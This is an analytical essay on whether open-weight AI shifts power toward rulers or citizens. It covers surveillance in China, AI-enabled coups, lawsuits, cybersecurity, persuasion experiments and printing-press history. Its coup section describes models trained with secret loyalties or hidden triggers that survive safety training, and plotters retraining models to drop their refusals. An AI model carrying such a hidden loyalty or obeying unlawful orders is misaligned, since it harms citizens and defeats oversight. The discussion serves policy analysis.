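Better technology makes it easier for both the government and the opposition to do more. The government does more to prevent opposition when it expects the opposition to be more active, but the opposition does less when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to fail. Better technology therefore always increases preventive repression. It may increase or reduce the opposition's effort, and it may also increase or reduce the government's chance of falling.

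The table shows a simple case with invented numbers. Each side's probability of success equals its effort, and an effort of e costs c × e²/2. From each row to the next, c halves for both sides.

| Cost c, the same for both sides | Government stops the group from organising | Group wins if it does organise | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
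| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

A shared tool at first puts this government in more danger and later makes it much safer, even though both sides always need the same resources. The government's advantage comes from the order of events, because successful prevention makes all the opposition's work worthless. In the third row, if the resources needed were halved for the opposition alone, the government would raise its rate of prevention from 50 to 67 per cent, and its chance of falling would dip to 22 per cent. It would still be worse off, because it would have to put more resources into repression. Dragu and Lupu prove more generally that technology helping only the opposition also increases preventive repression, and that an authoritarian government would want to keep it out.

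If the model is right, visible protests are a poor guide to who benefits from a technology, because they leave out the movements that never started. Similarly, fewer shootings of protesters could mean that governments respect human rights more or that they have become better at preventing protests. Activists' early successes with a new technology can also mislead. In a 2022 article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu warn that governments are sometimes slower than activists to learn a new tool, but can then put huge resources into using it for repression.

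Xu tested a related idea on Chinese counties. A dictator facing the authoritarian data problem that Yang described cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. The cheapest way to prevent protest is then to keep the dissatisfied majority content with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them costs less than this spending.

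Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005 and some 280 finished later, so Xu could compare how their counties' budgets changed. Counties where the first phase was finished increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more than the others, depending on the statistical method.

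The project's next phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. On average, each of these counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, a large effect when the average was 0.13. In the first-phase data, welfare spending also grew more slowly where police had the system. The shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase cannot explain all of it.

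The system was not assigned at random, and the prisoner data come from human-rights organisations' lists, which miss some cases. The difference in arrests had also disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or people may have learned to hide. The study period ended before police could use large language models, but the mechanism applies to any tool for finding opponents.

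In these counties, spending on human enforcers rose as information improved. The budget figures exclude most of the cost of the surveillance system, so the increase was for the people who act on its alerts. At this stage of automation, software made police more useful and did not replace them.

### Governing with fewer people

More capable AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Xu points out that a large bureaucracy of human agents is expensive and may itself threaten a dictator. Software can read and sort reports without the risk that agents will form a faction against the ruler.

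Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment than in-person surveillance. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities and found that both kinds discouraged civic participation. But digital surveillance was less likely to damage trust between people or the regime's legitimacy, apparently because no human agent intrudes on private life.

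In China, machines do not yet do most of the work of domestic spying. In Cheung's interview, Pei emphasises its labour-intensive side and considers human organisation more important to the state's control than facial recognition. A government that copied the software without that organisation would probably get much weaker results.

Automation of office work may matter sooner than automated weapons. Officials often coerce people by changing a record, for example to stop a pension, refuse a passport or withdraw a trading licence. Clerks who dislike such an order can delay it, lose the file or warn the person concerned. An AI agent connected to the pension system can carry out the order in seconds, and its operator can use an open-weight model to run it. Such coercion works only against people who depend on something the state controls, but in a modern state that includes nearly everyone with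 a bank account.

AI can also help a ruler watch the enforcers. Soldiers are much safer refusing an order if others refuse too, so those considering it need to find out what their comrades think. At the earlier estimate of about 4 cents per person per year, a ruler could have a model read everything that 100,000 police officers write for about $4,400 a year. An army can also require its members to use phones that it monitors, which makes the data much easier to get. Officers would soon learn to keep their doubts out of their messages, but that would also make it harder to organise. The ruler would still have to trust whoever runs the monitoring.

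By reducing the number of police a ruler needs, automation could let the regime survive many more refusals to work. If a ruler has 100,000 police and needs 60,000 to keep control, the regime is in danger once just over 40,000 refuse. If software cuts the number needed to 10,000, more than 90,000 have to refuse. The ruler can also pick the 10,000 most loyal and pay them several times as much. But automation also makes some people harder to replace. A few hundred engineers who maintain the system might be able to stop it, while thousands of clerks would have had to organise to do the same.

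Physical force is harder to automate than paperwork. Armies have so far used drones mainly to observe and strike, and they need people to launch, repair and supply them. An arrest means getting into a building and subduing a struggling person without killing them. A language model provides none of this. A ruler with armed drones and few loyal police could frighten people off the streets, but governing a city day to day would be much harder.

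### Coups that need few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that small groups have found it difficult to seize power because they need other people's cooperation, and that AI could remove that need. They identify three sources of danger: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours based largely on their paper, points out that soldiers can mutiny against unlawful orders, while a military might design automated weapons to follow orders unscrupulously.

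In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes how an automated military coup might happen. The plotters would not need to control every unit. A few battalions with no technological advantage have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Hadshar accepts that these scenarios may sound far-fetched and hopes that armed forces will be cautious, but fears that rivalry between great powers could push them to deploy automated military systems too soon.

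Open weights are most effective at countering exclusive access to AI. In the extreme case, which Hadshar calls overwhelming cognitive advantage, one group has so much more skilled AI labour than everyone else that it can outwit or out-build a whole country. If everyone can download a model nearly as good, that advantage shrinks, though a group with private models and extra chips still keeps some of it. Hadshar therefore recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as the US Congress and auditors.

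Wide access to open models does almost nothing to equalize political power if the army's AI obeys a single leader. A citizen with an identical copy of the model cannot command the drones that the army's copy controls. Publishing a model may even help the leader, because a president who has no AI company can fine-tune a public model to follow presidential orders.

A company or foreign agency might train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to behave normally while favouring whoever trained it. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of outsiders can look for signs of this. They may still miss them, since researchers at Anthropic have trained models with hidden triggers that survived the usual safety training, as 80,000 Hours notes. And if a developer hid a loyalty in a popular open model, every police force and ministry that installed it would be using a model with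 that loyalty.

The public can also learn little by inspection about a version that the army has altered. Outsiders could detect changes by comparing the army's file with the public one, but only if the army let them see its file. Even then, the comparison would not show what the changes do.

Hacking is another way to gain control of military systems. Shared weights could help defenders find flaws first, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, but an attacker with a better private model may find flaws that defenders using the public one miss.

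Hadshar's economic argument applies even without a coup. Governments have a practical reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and are less likely to rebel. This reason would weaken if AI did nearly all the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes. Strikes and uprisings would also lose their effect, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force that could compel a government.

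Open weights could speed this up, because employers can use a free model to replace workers as easily as workers can use it to help themselves. Open weights would also spread the income among more firms, so a government would depend less on one or two AI companies for its revenue. But if those firms are automated, the government may still have no greater need for its citizens' labour.

### When nobody can refuse to supply the model

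A ruler who relies on a closed model also needs its supplier's cooperation. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. OpenAI had earlier turned down Israel's Unit 8200.

A company's refusal is a weak check on a government. The company may change its mind, the government may put pressure on it, and a competitor may take the contract. The decision to refuse also depends on the judgement of a few executives whom nobody elected. But when a company can refuse, the government has to explain to outsiders what it wants a model for, and the argument may become public. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't need a company's permission.

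### What still holds rulers back

Other checks do not depend on the supplier. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers hesitated to use force, while members of parliament climbed fences to get in. Within three hours they had voted to end martial law, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The attempt failed because parliament, the court, and many soldiers and citizens did not go along with it. Machines that obeyed orders to guard the doors of parliament might have helped Yoon, but a better chatbot would have been of little use to him.

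Divided command offers similar protection. The United States has about 18,000 law-enforcement agencies, most of which answer to cities, counties and states, not to the president. One agency may refuse an order that another carries out, and a governor can challenge the order in court. AI would weaken this protection if most agencies used systems that a single supplier could change remotely. With open weights, each agency can control its own copy, so publishing weights supports federalism where local governments already have their own police and budgets.

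Armed rivals abroad limit rulers too. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, campaigns facing a violent crackdown were more than three times as likely to succeed if a foreign state openly supported them, although international sanctions made no measurable difference. Hadshar adds that most powerful people have a lot to lose if one small group takes over, so they have reason to resist. She also suggests that would-be dictators may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them. These checks are strongest in countries that already have several centres of power, and much weaker where one party controls the courts, the army and the press.

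Developers could also try to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious officer would. Hadshar recommends work on law-following AI, which means training AI systems to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. Such a drone would refuse an order to surround parliament if it recognised the order as unlawful. 80,000 Hours also proposes giving military AI principles against attacking civilians and requiring several independent people to authorise extreme actions.

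The value of law-following AI depends on the law. It might work well against an elected president who tries to stay in office illegally, because the constitution forbids what the president is ordering. It would do little against a government that writes its own laws, and a machine that applied those laws without exception would lack the leniency that human officials sometimes quietly show.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train it not to refuse, which is a serious objection for open models. However, retraining takes time, and so does installing the new version in thousands of vehicles and offices. Plotters inside an army would have to do both before anyone noticed, which is difficult if the weapons accept only software that several independent bodies have approved. A ruler who already controls those bodies can spend years on the work, and the lawful model that everyone else has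 downloaded will not prevent it.

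## Where shared weights help citizens against institutions

Most disputes between people and institutions are about rent, wages, benefits or permits, and the side with the better case can win where officials follow the rules. When an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, for instance, it has a legal department, while the patient may not know what the policy covers. If both can consult the same excellent model, the insurer loses much of its advantage, although it is still far richer. But a downloaded model cannot protect anyone from a ruler who commands the police.

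### What a free model can replace

Institutions employ lawyers, accountants and engineers all year. Most people cannot afford to hire one for even a week, so they usually do without. A model that gives competent advice for a few cents is therefore worth more to them than to an institution that already has experts.

Many disputes require only a fixed amount of work. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that people insured through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, although insurers reversed 44 per cent of the appealed denials. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, but many patients seem to have given up on claims they could have won. They may have needed only a competent letter, and once a reviewer has to answer that letter, the insurer's other resources matter little.

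These two benefits come from any cheap model, open or closed. Open weights also prevent a provider from refusing or withdrawing service, such as when a newspaper is investigating the provider or one of its customers. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that a company's power to revoke access comes from its service contract, not the model, so it affects only the company's own customers. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the open letter against restrictions.

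He also warns that power is moving to the software around the model, which determines what the model can read, remember and do. Farmers had a similar problem when they owned their tractors but the manufacturer controlled the software. A tenants' union that runs an open model inside a company's closed application could still lose its files and history if the company changed its terms.

Models can also make it easier for small groups to organise. Volunteers who run a tenants' association have to translate notices, keep minutes and compare leases. With a model, they can do much of this in an evening, and may find that the landlord has overcharged everyone in the building in the same way. Members still have to trust one another and be willing to risk a quarrel with the landlord.

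Political campaigns already use AI to make up for a shortage of volunteers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia and used chatbots to text voters. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day.

### Quick individuals and slow institutions

The security expert Bruce Schneier has long argued that advantages of this kind tend to be temporary. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Bruce Schneier On The Feudal Internet And How To Fight It*, he wrote that dissidents, criminals and other marginal groups were the first to use the internet because they could move faster. Governments and large companies were slower, but they already had more power for the internet to magnify, so they eventually used it more effectively.

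Schneier calls the delay before institutions catch up a "security gap". He wrote in P2P Foundation's *The feudal mode of computing (2)* that police took a decade to catch up with online criminals, and he expected the gap to widen as technology changed faster. If new open models keep arriving before institutions have adapted to the old ones, small groups could stay ahead for years.

But his argument depends on everyone being able to get a new technology at about the same time. Selected institutions sometimes get the most capable AI first, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. A small group that relies on open weights can adopt a model quickly, but that model may already be months behind what the group's opponent has.

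### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg applies his balance-of-power argument to the courts. He argues that if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer, rather than just one person, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

He is probably right about skill. Two equally good lawyers will both find the relevant clause and the weak point in the other side's evidence, so the result depends more on the facts. This effect is strongest in small disputes with strict procedures. If a tribunal takes one afternoon to decide from a few documents who keeps a rental deposit, the landlord gains little from more legal work than the tenant can get from the same model.

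Equal skill helps less where the richer side can prolong the case. A company can demand thousands of documents, ask for postponements and appeal. Suppose an employee who is owed wages has a 60 per cent chance of winning any one hearing without a good adviser and a 90 per cent chance with one. If the employer appeals twice, the employee has to win three times. The adviser raises the chance of payment from 22 to 73 per cent, but three hearings can take years, and an employee with rent to pay may settle for half the money. AI can answer the employer's motions cheaply, but it does not cover court fees or days off work.

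Some parties also gain from being in court often. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that insurers, landlords and other "repeat players" can settle the cases they might lose and fight the ones likely to set a useful precedent. Over time, the rules come to favor them. A patient with only one claim can't choose among cases this way, even with the same lawyer.

Advice may also be a poor substitute for representation. In a Massachusetts experiment published in 2013, James Greiner and colleagues helped tenants facing eviction with their forms and gave them instructions on how to proceed. They then offered a randomly chosen half of the tenants a lawyer to handle the whole case. About two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one third of the others. A chatbot that drafts documents is more like the limited help than the lawyer, who also negotiated and spoke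 in court.

### What happened when people took AI to court

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11 per cent of cases involved people representing themselves, known as pro se litigants. The share rose to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. The increase was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit, foreclosure and other areas where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts. The share hardly changed in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise.

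Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase in lawsuits, because everybody got access to it at once, which left no comparison group without it.

So far, easier entry has not brought a higher success rate. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints written without a court form, some with signs of AI drafting and some without. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. The plaintiffs were more often first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants do not explain the increase. Levy told MLex that pro se litigants still very rarely win (*AI Drives Spike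 In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

The dismissal rate may have risen because people with weak cases, who would once have given up before filing, can now write a complaint, so the rise does not show that AI makes a given case worse. Cohen-Sasson found that pro se plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152. If the same share of them won, 55 per cent more people would get something from the courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* likewise suggests that Shah and Levy's data may be a sign that AI is helping people reach court without a lawyer, and perhaps win.

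State courts handle nearly all American lawsuits, and AI appears to be even more common there. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Self-representation is growing in Australia too. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that the Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings by self-represented people in 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier, though the court's figures do not show that AI caused the rise.

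### Courts and agencies with too much to read

AI makes drafting easier, so weak parties can also submit large numbers of documents, but somebody has to read them. In the federal courts that Shah and Levy could study, the number of filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of pro se cases had risen by 158 per cent by 2025. The cases did not end any sooner, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal gave litigants a similar warning. Lawyers add to the problem. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how three Florida appeal judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

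Institutions that are sued also face higher costs. Mortgage companies face a wave of self-filed suits with invented citations and discredited arguments, according to *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026). The expense of answering may lead a company to settle, which gives plaintiffs some leverage whether or not they are right. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) argues that defence firms and underfunded courts pay for the wider access.

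The companies are adapting, as Schneier's argument would predict. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers recommend a consistent process for assessing such claims early and controlling costs. A company that receives hundreds of similar suits can automate much of its response. A longer queue of cases does the most harm to people who cannot wait.

The evidence is less encouraging for benefit appeals than for lawsuits in general. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of pro se plaintiffs in Social Security cases, which are mostly appeals over disability benefits, fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Lawyers often take these cases for a share of the back payments, so many claimants already had representation. The data do not cover the earlier appeals within the agency, where a chatbot might help claimants more.

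Consumer complaints provide better evidence that AI can help. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that people who wrote theirs with AI were more likely to get relief from the bank or lender. The researchers used statistical methods and experiments to check that AI was the cause. But a well-written complaint may stand out less once everyone can send one. Agencies also have limited time to read. In Britain, for example, a service called Objector charges £45 to write an objection to a planning application, and council officers have to consider each one.

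None of these studies isolates the effect of open weights. Shah and Levy link the change in the courts to the spread of ChatGPT and similar services, most of which run closed models. A person with a legal problem would mainly gain privacy from open weights, along with a source of advice that no company can withdraw during the case.

### One patch for everybody who installs it

Zuckerberg similarly argues in his essay that if everyone had a cybersecurity superintelligence, computer systems would become safer than they are today, because people would use it to harden and update them.

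This is plausible partly because defenders have to fix each flaw only once. When programmers fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safe from it, and attackers have to find another. Phones often install updates automatically, so a human-rights group that fears government spyware can benefit from a fix by Apple or Google without having security staff.

Open models have already helped with computer security. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, which relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident in the summer of 2026. Defenders can also use an open model without sending records of a break-in to another company, and it is less likely to refuse to analyse an attack because the request looks like hacking. But Hugging Face has skilled engineers, which a school or a small charity may lack.

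A patch can also increase the danger to people who install it late. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the programmers fixed, and AI speeds this up. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a patch into a working attack and now need two. An organisation that installs updates after a week used to be safe and is now exposed for five days. A clinic that takes 90 days was exposed for 60 and is now exposed for 88. The first organisation can use AI to install patches within a day, but the clinic may have old equipment that nobody dares to update and no money to replace it.

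Late patching did serious damage long before language models. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft published a patch that would have protected most of their computers. The hospitals needed staff to install the update, not a better tool for finding the flaw.

The people who write the patches can be short of time too. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. Better models produce better reports, but maintainers still need time to check even the correct ones.

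Zuckerberg expects broad access to be decisively safer once superintelligence can make most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning mathematically proven to be free of whole classes of flaw. That would remove much of the attackers' advantage in searching for flaws. But employees could still give away passwords, and old machines would stay vulnerable until somebody replaced them.

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei rejects the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants developers to settle the question by testing models before release. His main example is biology, where defence can take years, so it is weak evidence about software that programmers can repair in a day. The delay between releasing a patch and installing it is a better reason to doubt the claim for software.

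Citizens could also lose access to open models after a serious attack. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicts that criminals will use open weights for hacking until the damage causes a panic and governments ban open weights. He would rather wait and see than support a ban now, partly because defenders may do better than he expects. If he is right about a ban, police and armies could probably keep using these models, while law-abiding citizens would have to give them up.

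### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is more central to politics than lawsuits or software, and AI has become very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the average change in rating, compared with a non-political chat.

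| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | How much more AI produced |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies were still 4 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be the amount of information it supplies, about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 under those limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

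In the remaining experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

For a small group, the difference in cost between the AI and the canvassers is even larger than the difference in skill. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. The AI wrote around 1,800 words in a typical conversation, which would cost about 4 cents at Moonshot's price for K3. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, but that those who already spend heavily on influence could get more from it.

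All six models in these experiments were closed, but open models can probably do much the same. In earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, extra training made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, about as persuasive as the closed GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its model will argue for, and so tilt a contest even when both sides have the same access. A campaign with its own copy of an open model does not depend on that decision.

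But the effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Reaching people who have not agreed to listen

Voters, unlike paid participants in an experiment, don't have to read what a chatbot writes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a setting closer to ordinary life. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed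 by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to talk about politics. They built the chatbot for the study, and their abstract does not identify the underlying model.

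A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. One percent of 10 million users is 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. Only a company with millions of users could attempt this, even if a citizens' group had the same weights.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports little sign of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements don't converse with voters as chatbots do, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

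Tadepalli reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters contacted by one campaign's chatbots replied to its text messages. At that rate, texting 100,000 people would bring 1,700 replies. Even if each conversation worked as well as the open one in the eight-week experiment, the campaign would change about 357 minds. A rival with ten times as many phone numbers and the money to text them would change about 3,570 with the same model.

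Reach therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven closed models all persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But these results apply only to people who have seen the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included the cost of getting voters' attention and estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, though the traditional methods were much easier to expand. A conversation costs only a few cents to generate, so almost all of the chatbot campaign's money would go on finding people willing to have one.

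Some citizens' groups have an audience that money cannot easily buy. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to one another, and the researchers caution that AI may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts. A union whose members read its messages can use an open model to prepare better arguments for its organisers to deliver. A richer opponent with the same model would first have to get those members to listen.

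## What earlier cheap and widely copied technologies did to power

People have used large language models widely for only about four years. The printing press had been in Europe for almost seventy years when it helped to split the Catholic Church. Older technologies are therefore the best evidence of what happens over decades when almost anyone can get a powerful tool.

### Cheap rifles and expensive bombs

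In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called rifles, muskets and hand grenades democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical ones. He thought an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have plunged the world into barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state. Since only three or four countries could make one, he expected two or three superstates to divide the world and rule it without fear of revolt.

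Open-weight models do not fit neatly into either group. The first copy of a model is enormously expensive, further copies are free, and every use costs money. Orwell noted that the breech-loading rifle used little ammunition, and the equivalent of ammunition for a model is inference compute. A tenant who rents a few minutes of K3 needs very little compute, while a ministry that runs thousands of copies day and night needs an industrial plant, as a navy with battleships did. Scores of countries could also make rifles, so rebels who lost one supplier could find another, whereas only a few companies make models close to the frontier.

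Orwell wrote that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only as long as nothing can counter it. Governments could buy muskets too, and a king who bought 50,000 could also pay, feed and drill the men who fired them. Orwell thought the musket made the American Revolution possible, but the Americans also had the help of a French fleet and army at the siege of Yorktown.

The rule was a poor predictor. Orwell feared that the bomb would leave subject peoples with no power to revolt, yet most European colonies became independent within thirty years. Nuclear weapons were of little use against guerrillas in a village or strikers in a port, and many independence movements had foreign support. In a particular contest, the most powerful technology of an age may matter less than one better suited to that contest.

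### Printing: reformers first, then princes

Johannes Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. Within a few decades, printers were working in more than two hundred European cities, according to Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?*, and the price of books fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500.

The Church was one of printers' first big customers. It ordered prayer books, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates that promised relief from punishment for sins. In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar, attacked the sale of indulgences. His 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies by 1520, according to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012). Luther did not need to own a press, because there was no copyright and transport was expensive, so printers in other cities reprinted whatever sold, at their own cost. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages,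 was easy to hide, and could be read aloud to people who could not read.

Rubin tested whether the printing press helped the Reformation. European cities with a press by 1500 were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant, but printers chose large cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways. To isolate the effect of printing, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, from which the technology spread. That distance should not have affected a city's religion in any other way, after accounting for its distance from Luther's Wittenberg and from Zürich, the other centre of reform.

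On this estimate, having a printing press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. Rubin's 2014 article gives at least 29 points for 1600. Rubin attributes the decline to politics and to the spread of presses to more cities.

The spread of the Reformation depended partly on politics from the start. The city councils of Strasbourg and Ulm brought in reforming preachers, and many princes welcomed the new doctrine because it strengthened them against the Church. Authorities in cities that accepted the Reformation usually then confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth. Cologne was one of the leading printing centres in the German lands, but its rulers kept it Catholic. In the Low Countries, the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555.

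German peasants used the press as well. In 1525 printers produced about 25,000 copies of the Twelve Articles, a list of demands that included an end to serfdom. The princes' armies crushed the revolt and killed perhaps 100,000 people. The peasants could spread their message, but the princes had cavalry and artillery. Printing helped move power from the Church to princes and city governments, but much less of it reached the people who heard the pamphlets read aloud.

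Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the press. Elizabeth Eisenstein, the best-known advocate of its importance, thought it transformed religion and learning. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the book, called it "ridiculous" to treat the Reformation as a product of printing. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that the press helped Luther greatly in Germany but doubt that the same pattern held elsewhere. Rubin's data cannot settle the question, because most of the religious variation among its cities comes from the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of mainly German states where Luther lived.

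### Printing and the merchants

The press also changed which cities prospered. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the next century than similar cities without one, though they had not been growing faster before they had presses. Ports with presses accounted for much of the difference.

Dittmar argues this happened because merchants could use what the printers sold. The first known printed mathematics textbook, published in Treviso in 1478, was written for young men going into trade. Later manuals taught bookkeeping and how to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates. Readers in inland towns could learn the same arithmetic but had less trade to apply it to than readers in ports. Some poor people also benefited. Thomas Platter, who wandered penniless across Europe and started school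 at 18, became a professor and printer.

Economic historians such as Gregory Clark and Joel Mokyr have found that printing had little effect on the economy as a whole. This need not contradict Dittmar, because cities of the time grew mainly by attracting migrants, so some could pull ahead of others while total output hardly changed. A city's growth relative to others matters more for questions of power than the change in total output.

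Being able to buy a printed book also didn't mean being able to make one. How to cast metal type remained close to a trade secret for nearly a century, until an Italian handbook described it in 1540. Established printers could keep competitors out too. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* tracks more than 7,000 printing firms and uses the early deaths of their owners as a natural experiment. When an owner died, the firm's output fell sharply, but more new firms entered the city's market and competition increased for years.

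### How governments caught up with the press

Rulers responded to printing by controlling the workshops. A press was heavy and noisy, and needed skilled workers and a steady supply of paper, so officials could find it much more easily than a pamphlet. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly of printing and the right to search for illegal presses. Two years later the pope issued a list of forbidden books for the whole Catholic Church.

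Censorship worked best where one authority controlled all the nearby presses. French writers whose books were banned at home could have them printed in Amsterdam and smuggled back. In England, censorship broke down when king and Parliament went to war in the 1640s, and Parliament let the last licensing law expire in 1695. People who run an open-weight model on rented servers have similar protection if they can use suppliers in several countries that do not cooperate with each other.

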